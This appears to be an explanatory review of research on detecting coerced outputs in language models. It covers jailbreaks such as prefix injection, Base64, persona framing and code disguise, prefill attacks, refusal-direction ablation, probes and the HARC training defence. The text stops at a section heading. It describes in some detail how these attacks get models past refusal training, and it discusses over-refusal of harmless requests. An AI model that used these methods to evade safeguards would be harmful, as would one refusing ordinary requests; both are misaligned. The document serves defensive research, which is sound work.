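# Detecting Coerced Outputs from Internal Conflict Signals in Language Models

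## What a coerced output is, and what would count as internal conflict

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. People keep finding ways around the refusals. A *coerced output* is text that a model produces because of outside pressure and would not produce if someone asked for it plainly.

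Researchers with access to a model's internals can record the numbers it computes while it writes and look for a *conflict signal*, a measurable sign that the model's own assessment or plan disagrees with the text it is producing. The sign may appear in those numbers or in the model's behaviour. A reliable signal might expose attacks that a filter that checks only the text would miss. "Conflict" here describes measurements and doesn't imply that the model is distressed or that someone has overridden its will.

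### Three ways to coerce a model

The best-known way to coerce an output is a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack in terms of a plain prompt P that asks for something forbidden (the paper's example asks which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign). The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P.

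A *prefill* works without persuading the model. Chat software marks each turn as the user's or the model's, and someone with the right access can write the opening of the model's turn, such as "Sure, here are the steps", which the model then continues.

An output can also be coerced by interfering with the model's computation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in 13 open chat models by removing or adding one vector, the refusal direction. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". That refusal is also a coerced output, even though its content is harmless.

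### What "would not produce" means

Calling an output "coerced" is a claim about behaviour, judged against what the model does when asked plainly. Wei and colleagues measured this baseline on 32 harmful prompts drawn from the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used on their own models. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unmodified prompts and Claude v1.3 answered none. The most effective combined jailbreaks raised the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output, to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude v1.3. This gap justifies the word "coerced", except for GPT-4's answer to the one prompt (3% of 32) that it also answers without a jailbreak.

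For harmless text, researchers need a baseline other than refusal. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, began with 1,527 low-stakes questions that offer two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which its choice never changed. If a model picks indie games all seven times, a passage in its own turn praising blockbusters is text it would not have produced. This is a minimal notion of preference, and it holds for one model under one set of instructions and settings, but researchers can check it.

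### Tokens, directions and probes

The pieces of text that a model predicts are *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. For every token the model keeps a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the *residual stream*. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer of the model reads from it and adds to it. Arditi and colleagues write one layer's work in two steps, here slightly simplified:

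$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to and including position *i*. The MLP, a small network, then processes position *i* on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes along the way.

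A *direction* is a vector in this space along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of prompts with the property, D⁺, and a set without it, D⁻, record the activation *h(x)* for each prompt at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

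Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three harmful prompts give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with a mean of (5, 2). Three harmless ones give (0, −2), (1, 0) and (2, −1), with a mean of (1, −1). The difference between the means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activation (3, 4) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 along this direction. The harmful mean scores 5.2 and the harmless mean 0.2, so the new prompt is closer to the harmful mean. Interference changes an activation by adding or subtracting along the same direction. Adding (4, 3) to the harmless mean turns it into the harmful mean, and subtracting 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from the new prompt's activation leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which scores zero.

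The formula picks up any difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts happen to end in full stops and the harmless ones in question marks, part of *v* encodes punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an example involving a supposed *harmfulness direction*, which is meant to track whether the model represents content as harmful, apart from whether it refuses. In 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings along this direction.

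A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and it has the same weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, one probe reached 99.5% accuracy on prompts from the same sources as its training data, but only 41.7% and 29.0% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. A difference between training data and later data is called a *distribution shift*. They then replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the wording pattern, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on the same model flagged about 79% of the rewrites of one collection as harmful. The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, was 40 to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

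### Why safety training fails

The idea that a jailbroken model might be in conflict goes back to 2023, when Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks work because of two failures of safety training.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". The instruction looks harmless, so training to follow instructions favours obeying it. A refusal would be unlikely to follow those words in ordinary text, so the original text-prediction training then favours answering. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts when the prefix was enthusiastic, but to 6% when it was "Hello!". Another attack forbade apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". It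 worked on 25% of the prompts, and on none when Wei and colleagues inverted the rules.

*Mismatched generalisation* occurs because the original training text is far broader than the safety training data, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered. The standard example is Base64, a scheme for writing data as strings of letters and digits. A model that learned to read Base64 can follow a request written in it, but may never have seen such a request refused. An attack using Base64 succeeded on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. It succeeded on 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the model could not understand the request.

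The two explanations imply different things about a model's internal state. If objectives compete, the safety objective should still be active while it loses, and the model should show some trace that it recognised the harm, even as it complies. If safety training failed to generalise, the model never recognised the harm, so nothing conflicts with its answer. Wei and colleagues, who had only chat access to the models, did not test this. They called their evidence indirect and left the internal mechanism to later research. Their strongest attacks also combine both methods, so many real jailbreaks don't fit either prediction cleanly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by this division.

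An early test gave evidence against the simple version. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language that let them produce both failures deliberately. For competing objectives, they combined a safe task with an unsafe one. For mismatched generalisation, they used task symbols missing from the safety training. They then compared each input's activations with the average for safe inputs and the average for unsafe ones. Successful attacks of both kinds produced activations similar to those for safe inputs, and the similarity was greater for more effective attacks, so this measure showed no conflict in either case. But it averaged activations over the output, where the models had learned to emit a single "null" token for anything unsafe. It may therefore have tracked whether a model was refusing, and missed a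 judgement of harm that was still present when the model did not refuse.

Later work on real models separates the two. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a role-play jailbreak left the harm reading high, much as competing objectives would suggest. Disguising a request as computer code lowered the reading to about the level of benign prompts, which fits mismatched generalisation. But the reading rose again once the model had begun the harmful answer, though less than for the other attacks. A model can therefore recognise the harm in a disguised request late and faintly, rather than never.

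### Four candidate signals

*Recognised harm alongside compliance* means that a model answers a request despite a high reading on a harmfulness direction. This is the signal we would expect from competing objectives, and *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports it for some jailbreaks. On its own it is weak evidence of conflict, because a model summarising a court report about a poisoning may also represent the content as harmful, even though nobody is forcing it.

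*Surprise at inserted text* indicates whether the model wrote the text itself. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it just before it appeared. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. *On-policy text*, which the model generated itself, consists mostly of tokens it had rated likely, while text from another writer contains more surprising ones. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an internal representation of surprise that influences output entropy, which is how spread out the next prediction is. Surprise shows that text came from another source, but such text doesn't necessarily conflict with the model's preferences.

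*Self-report* is the model's answer when someone asks whether it wrote or meant the text in its turn. G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports use a different mechanism from a readout of surprise, and that this mechanism operates only when someone asks. A model can therefore react to inserted text and still answer that it wrote the text.

*Interruption or reversal* happens in the text. The model breaks off mid-answer, with something like "Wait, let me reconsider", and returns to what it would have said. Anyone can observe this without access to activations, and of the four signals it is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by conflict. It is hard to interpret when the inserted text is harmful. Wang and colleagues point out in their prefill study that a model that declines to continue a speech about taking over the world may be refusing the content without recognizing that someone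 else wrote the opening. They used questions about video games for this reason.

### A two-by-two test

To find out what a detector responds to, one has to vary the content and the coercion separately.

| | Free production | Coerced production |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | The model answers a harmful request that someone put plainly | A jailbreak or prefill obtains an answer that the model refuses when asked plainly |
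| **Harmless content** | An ordinary answer, including one on a sensitive subject | A prefill praises blockbusters in the turn of a model that always picks indie games |

A conflict detector must respond to coercion, so its readings should rise from left to right in both rows. If they rise only from the bottom row to the top, it is a content classifier, which may be useful but does not detect conflict.

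Many evaluations compare only two of the four cells, jailbroken harmful answers and ordinary harmless ones, which can be very misleading. Suppose a detector flags 90% of coerced harmful outputs, 85% of free harmful ones, 6% of coerced harmless ones and 4% of free harmless ones. On average across the four cells, coercion raises its flag rate by 3.5 percentage points, while harmful content raises it by 82.5. An evaluation that compared only the 90% and the 4% would make it look like an excellent detector of coercion.

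Real probes can do worse than that. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe on the middle layers of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Given a random harmful prompt and a random benign one, the probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts in their plain form but none after an attacker rewrote them, because the rewriting moved their scores into the benign range. The attacker was searching for prompts that the probe would pass, so zero is a worst case. Still, pressure lowered this probe's scores, and a conflict detector needs scores that rise under pressure. A second probe, on an early layer, separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones, which suggests that it mostly detected topic.

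The free harmless cell needs harmless prompts on sensitive themes, since *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that these can resemble harmful prompts inside the model. The training set described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) has harmful and benign requests, each in plain and in jailbreak style, and *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) adopts the same four groups. These groups do not match the table's cells, because the benign requests in jailbreak style ask for things that a model would do anyway and so do not coerce it. They belong in the free harmless cell, where they can show whether a detector merely reacts to style.

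For prefills, the table does not separate conflict from authorship. The prefilled text opposes the model's preference, but it also wasn't written by the model, so a detector of foreign text would also respond throughout the right-hand column. Wang and Mahajan's group addressed this by including prefills that argue for the option the model already prefers. A detector that responds to these as strongly as to the opposing prefills is detecting authorship rather than conflict.

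## Jailbreaks that separate recognising harm from refusing

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are explanations of jailbreaks with different implications for whether the model recognises the harm in the request it answers. Testing this requires measuring recognition and refusal separately. Researchers developed ways to do so between 2024 and 2026, starting with refusal.

### A direction that causes refusal

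By 2024, several groups had shown that harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations in chat models. Arditi and colleagues tested whether one such difference causes refusal. In each of 13 models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they calculated the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They measured these activations at the *template tokens*, the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the user's instruction and the model's answer.

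For the causal test, the researchers removed the direction while the models answered 100 harmful instructions and added it while they answered 100 harmless ones. The results, described earlier, show that the refusals depended on the direction and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful, since an answer without such a phrase can still be harmless.

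They then tested a jailbreak that appends an apparently meaningless string to a harmful request. On Qwen 1.8B Chat, they ran 128 harmful instructions in plain form, with the attack string, and with a random string of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction was high for the plain instructions and for those with the random string, but with the attack string it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The cause was visible in the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the attack string they attended mainly to the string. This evidence comes from one small model and one attack string.

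It is also unclear what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and wrote that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger". If it represents harm, the attack string stopped the model from recognising the harm, but if it represents only the decision to refuse, the model may have recognised the harm all along. They noted that their result contrasted with a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, in which such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the model represents harm and refusal separately.

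### Whether one direction is enough

Later work has complicated the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for vectors by their effects instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse and removing it made the model comply, with little change to harmless answers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such vectors, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination

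$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of a few perpendicular vectors *b*, leaving out the case where every λ is zero, and any direction in it controls refusal. They also found refusal directions that are independent in a stricter sense, in that interfering with one leaves the others unaffected.

There are also different types of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 of them in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals to help with crime, to answer questions that are too incomplete, and to answer questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On Gemma 2 9B the typical similarity was only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

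Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. On Gemma, each one pushed refusals above 90% on harmful and benign prompts alike, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. Removing the most effective direction from a single type cancelled 14% of Gemma's refusals, 39% of Llama 3 8B's and 74% of Qwen 7B's, whereas removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types cancelled 81%, 70% and 87%. The types therefore seem to share a common component that no single type captures fully. When a conflict detector gives a low reading on one refusal direction, the model may still have a tendency to refuse along another.

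### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, started from the observation that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens were left out of the prompt. This suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole instruction. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token before the answer.

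Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so most prompts can't be used to tell whether a token position tracks harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore used harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, all without jailbreaks. At the last token of the instruction, the accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful instructions, and the refused harmless ones resembled other harmless ones. At the last template token, prompts instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

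Zhao and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the template token might also track harm, and that the model might have misjudged the exceptions. It would then accept a harmful request because it mistook the request for a harmless one.

To rule this out, they designed a task in which recognising harm and sounding like a refusal call for opposite answers. After a harmless instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. The model normally replies "No". Adding the *harmfulness direction*, taken from the last instruction token, changed the reply to "Certainly", as expected of a vector that changes the model's judgement. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as expected of a vector that only makes the model sound like it is refusing. In separate tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2,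 adding the harmfulness direction also made the models refuse harmless instructions, so judging a prompt harmful normally leads a model to refuse.

This is the best evidence so far that a harm reading reflects something like a judgement. But it shows only that the direction affects the model's judgement when the model is asked for one, and the model may not make the same judgement while answering an ordinary request. Readings at this position can also depend on which token ends the instruction, so comparisons between prompts with different endings need care.

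On jailbreak prompts, refusal readings were low overall, but harm readings stayed high for some types of attack. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to block refusal without removing the model's recognition of harm. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour reversed but their harm readings hardly changed.

### Three attacks, before and during the answer

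All of these readings come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chua and colleagues extended the measurements into the answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two open chat models, and computed their directions from 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. For the prompt they used the two positions from Zhao's group, which gave a harm direction and a refusal direction. For the answer they averaged the activations over its first 32 tokens and computed two more:

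$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Each *h̄* is the average activation over one kind of answer: harmful answers, ordinary answers to harmless prompts, or refusals. The models would not normally write the harmful answers, so the researchers removed the refusal direction to obtain them.

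The directions are useful only where they differ. Around layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers, all four overlapped heavily, so a high reading on one meant a high reading on the rest. By layer 27, the harm directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions, while the two harm directions still resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions. Chua and colleagues therefore took their main readings at layer 27, using successful jailbreaks. The attacks used persona framing, in which the model is asked to play a character without restrictions; iterative rewriting, in which another model keeps rephrasing the request until it works; or disguise as computer code.

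| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Harm reading on the prompt | Refusal reading on the prompt | Readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | Both high |
| Iterative rewriting | Negative | Raised | Both high |
| Disguise as code | About as low as for harmless prompts | About as low as for harmless prompts | Both moderate |
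| Harmless request | Low | Low | Both low |

Persona framing and disguise as code roughly match the two failures of safety training described earlier. Iterative rewriting doesn't fit either failure as well. It makes a request look like an educational or safety-minded question, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is why the harm reading falls below that of ordinary harmless prompts.

The central finding is that, for persona framing and iterative rewriting, the harm and refusal readings rose to about the level seen with plain harmful requests while the model was writing its answer. For the rewriting attack, the harm reading went from negative on the prompt to high during the answer. The researchers think the refusal signal comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. The readings are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, since a signal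 can appear during an answer without being able to stop it at any point.

The rewriting attack also fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, because their own readings show this attack raising it. If a high refusal reading normally leads to a refusal, something must have prevented one here. The attack may raise a different refusal direction from the one that matters, as the work on cones would allow, or refusal may also depend on the harm reading. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

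A model has to understand a request disguised as code in order to answer it, so a low harm reading can't simply mean that the model failed to decode the text. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) examined a related attack that writes requests in a different script. Models refused more often when they could recover a request's meaning, but still refused only 18.0% of those requests, compared with 8.1% of the rest. The attack also obtained little of use, as only 116 of 12,000 answers contained specific harmful content.

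### How far the pattern generalises

The results were clearest on Llama. On Qwen, the code attack again looked like a harmless prompt, but persona framing and iterative rewriting both gave moderate to high readings on both directions, so they were harder to tell apart. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point, since its layer-by-layer analysis describes the harm reading for iterative rewriting as negative on both models. The researchers also computed the four directions for models from the Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, but did not repeat the attacks on them. The two answer directions stayed distinct in all five families, but the separation between the prompt directions varied.

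Each model in the study also comes from a single training run, and results can differ between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tested 150 small models, including pairs that shared the same training data and safety training but started from different random seeds. The rates at which each prompt broke the two models in a pair correlated at 0.811, compared with 0.984 for models that shared the original training run. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on its counterpart only 27% of the time. An account of how persona framing works on one copy of Llama may therefore be partly specific to that copy.

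An earlier study appears to contradict the persona result. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four chat models. They found that successful jailbreaks, including those that assign the model an evil persona, lowered the harm reading in most of the models. They derived their harm direction by contrasting each harmful question with a harmless version that ChatGPT had written using most of the same words.

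Much of the disagreement probably comes from where each group measured. Ball and colleagues took their reading at the tag that ends the instruction, which is a template token, and Zhao's group later found that such tokens mainly track refusal. The drop in recognised harm that Ball and colleagues reported may therefore have been largely a drop in refusal. Because Arditi's group had already linked this tag to refusal, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the question. The drop was then smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as one would expect if the original reading mixed harm with refusal.

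Even on Ball and colleagues' own measure, the size of the drop in the harm reading didn't predict whether a jailbreak succeeded. An evil-persona jailbreak succeeded on 97% of prompts with Qwen1.5 14B but lowered the reading relatively little. Hiding the request among poetry tasks lowered it more than most attacks did, but succeeded on only 33% of prompts with Vicuna 13B. They concluded that suppressing the model's recognition of harm is probably not the only way a jailbreak can work, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

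They did find something the attacks share. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other types of jailbreak that had previously succeeded. Depending on the vector and the model, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 57 to 71%. So attacks that look different in Chua's readings may still have a common component, and the three-way division above doesn't imply three unrelated mechanisms.

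### Does the model know what it is writing?

Chua and colleagues say that the model "knows what it is producing" but doesn't turn that knowledge into a refusal. If they are right, this is close to the internal conflict that a safeguard could detect. The harm reading alone doesn't support their claim, because they built the direction by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones. Any harmful answer should therefore score high, whether or not anything in the model opposes it.

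The two-by-two test also requires harmful text that a model wrote freely, and the study has none. Even the harmful answers used to build the direction came from models whose refusal direction the researchers had removed, so those answers were also coerced.

The harm direction also seems to register that the exchange concerns something harmful, whichever way the model responds. The published numbers imply that it doesn't simply measure how harmful the text is. At layer 27 on Llama, the harm and refusal directions for the answer have a cosine similarity of 0.27. The refusal direction points from the average harmful answer to the average refusal, so the positive similarity means that refusals score higher for harm, on average, than harmful answers do, even though a sentence such as "I cannot help with that request" contains nothing harmful. The effect is stronger on Qwen, where the similarity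 is 0.69.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found similar evidence in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of an answer gradually instead of writing from left to right. Its classifier reads the activations at the answer's positions before the model has filled them in. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. Harmful requests that the model refused also scored high, so the classifier was mostly detecting harmfulness rather than refusal. However, a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, which suggests that refusal contributes to the score in some cases.

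The refusal reading during the answer is a better candidate for a conflict signal. The refusal direction comes from two kinds of text, which both respond to harmful requests but differ in whether the model complied. A high reading while the model is complying is therefore surprising, and harmful content alone doesn't obviously explain it.

More ordinary explanations remain possible. Chua and colleagues took each group's reading at the token where it peaked, because different attacks produce their signals at different points. A high peak shows that the signal appeared somewhere in the answer, perhaps only briefly. If a jailbroken answer includes a warning or disclaimer, the peak could fall there and reflect visible refusal-like text. On Qwen, the two directions overlap, so a high harm reading would raise the refusal reading anyway. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need readings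 at every token, with disclaimers excluded, and an intervention like the one Zhao's group used on the prompt. Until then, it is safer to say only that harm-related activity returns during many coerced answers, and that refusal-related activity may return with it.

### Training harm and refusal to fire together

If a model recognises harm without refusing, one remedy is to tie the two together. HARC, the training method that gives Chua and colleagues' paper its name, does this by penalising a model whenever a harmful prompt fails to produce a high reading on both directions. With *p* for the cosine similarity between an activation and a direction, the penalty is

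$$L = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

A prompt with a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal reading. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive reading. It applies the same rule during the answer, so the model can still refuse if it recognises harm late. The training also includes ordinary refusal examples and a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

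The researchers tested the result with four attacks: iterative rewriting, persuasion, nested fictional scenes and disguise as code. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Their "attack success rate" is the average of a judge model's harmfulness grades, rescaled from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 could mean that half the answers complied fully or that all complied halfway. The table also shows *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on two standard test sets.

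| | Llama: original | Llama: refusal examples only | Llama: HARC | Qwen: original | Qwen: refusal examples only | Qwen: HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack score | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| Over-refusal on CoCoNot | 7.4% | 27.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 40.9% | 4.2% |

Ordinary training on refusals accounts for much of the drop in attack success, but it makes the models refuse many more harmless requests. HARC lowers attack success further while keeping over-refusal near or below its original level. To isolate the effect of coupling the directions, Chua and colleagues also trained versions with every part of the method except the coupling. On three of the attacks, adding the coupling cut the average score from 0.233 to 0.120 on Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 on Qwen. The coupling therefore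 roughly halved the remaining attack success, a much smaller reduction than the headline factors.

The results by attack match the earlier readings fairly well. On Llama, the score for iterative rewriting fell from 0.470 to 0.060, while the score for disguise as code fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The method strengthens a signal that is already present, and that signal is weak when requests are disguised. The four attacks did not include persona framing, the clearest case of recognised harm without refusal and the strongest motivation for coupling, so the study doesn't show whether coupling works against it.

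On larger models, the average attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-72B, but over-refusal rose on both test sets. On CoCoNot, it rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen. The evaluation did not include attackers who know about the method and design prompts around it. An attacker who can retrain the model could undo the protection on Llama-3.1-8B with about 160 harmful examples.

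## Prefilled answers and refusal that comes late

Unlike the jailbreaks in the previous section, which all change the request, a prefill changes only the start of the answer. This makes it a cleaner test of whether anything inside the model conflicts with the text as it appears.

### Why a prefill works

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the attack as

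$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x,\ \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

Here *x* is the request, the *ŷ* are the *k* tokens the attacker wrote, and $y_{k+1}$ is the first token the model generates. The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens, so if they express agreement to help, a refusal is unlikely to follow, whoever wrote them.

Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a prefill leaves the activations over the prompt unchanged, as Kwon (2026) points out in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals from 100% of harmful prompts to 3%. The harmful prompts that the model now answered still had an average harm score of 0.975 on a probe of the last prompt token, compared with 0.055 for benign prompts. The model's activations encoded the harm before it complied, but this doesn't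 show that anything in the model opposed the answer once it had begun.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the weakness to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared chat models with their base versions, which had no safety training, on a set of harmful answers. At each position *k* they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

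$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the predictions agree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once started, finishes it with probability 0.6, so it produces the whole answer with probability 0.3. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.0006. But if a prefill supplies the start, the model still finishes the answer with probability 0.6.

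Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example answers rarely write one that begins to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, so training seldom produces a harmful continuation to penalise. Because models tend to continue an answer the way it began, prefilling a refusal can also make their answers safer. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to 2.1 to 16.4% when Qi's group prefilled the opening of a refusal.

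Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its answer was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful response, and in 57.0% when it was prefilled with 40. After Qi and colleagues trained it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, the rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later method that trains models in stages. This method suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and it also improved resistance to prefills.

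### How widespread the weakness is

Struppek's group ran the largest test of prefills so far, on 50 open-weight models. They used 23 strategies, with five variants each, on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An attack counted as successful only if two separate judge models both rated the output as strongly helpful to the attacker.

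Every model was vulnerable, and attack success rates were often above 95%. The highest rates are for an attacker who tries all 115 prefills on a request and needs only one to work. With the single best strategy, which still allows five attempts, success ranged from 74% on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on several other recent models. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted better, but attacks still succeeded on 75% of requests when the attacker could use every strategy. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Prefills that expressed generic agreement to help worked only 19.6% of the time on average, and prefills that named the topic did better.

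The researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so much of what it writes after a prefill is text it would sometimes write anyway. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably without a prefill, so its prefilled answers are better examples of coerced outputs.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer. After a prefill in the reasoning, they typically gave the harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the attacker can read the reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B instead rejected most prefills in its reasoning, and attacks succeeded on only 25% of requests even with every strategy available. Attacks that skipped the reasoning stage, however, succeeded on at least 99%.

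### Which services still accept prefills

Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to enforce a format such as JSON and to keep a character consistent in role play, but the company has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support prefills, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, return an error. According to the 7 October notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, prefills in code written for Haiku 4.5 may fail, which implies that the older model accepted them. A Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that Claude Opus 4.7 also rejected a prefill on that platform.

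Anthropic's policy doesn't apply to other providers. Struppek's group wrote in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also prefill its response with any text.

A conflict detector could help against prefills only on hosted services that accept them. A company that rejects prefills doesn't need a detector for this attack, and a person who runs the model at home can switch the detector off. A detector that works in the middle of an answer could also help against jailbreak prompts that get the model to write the compliant opening itself.

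### What happens inside the model during a prefill

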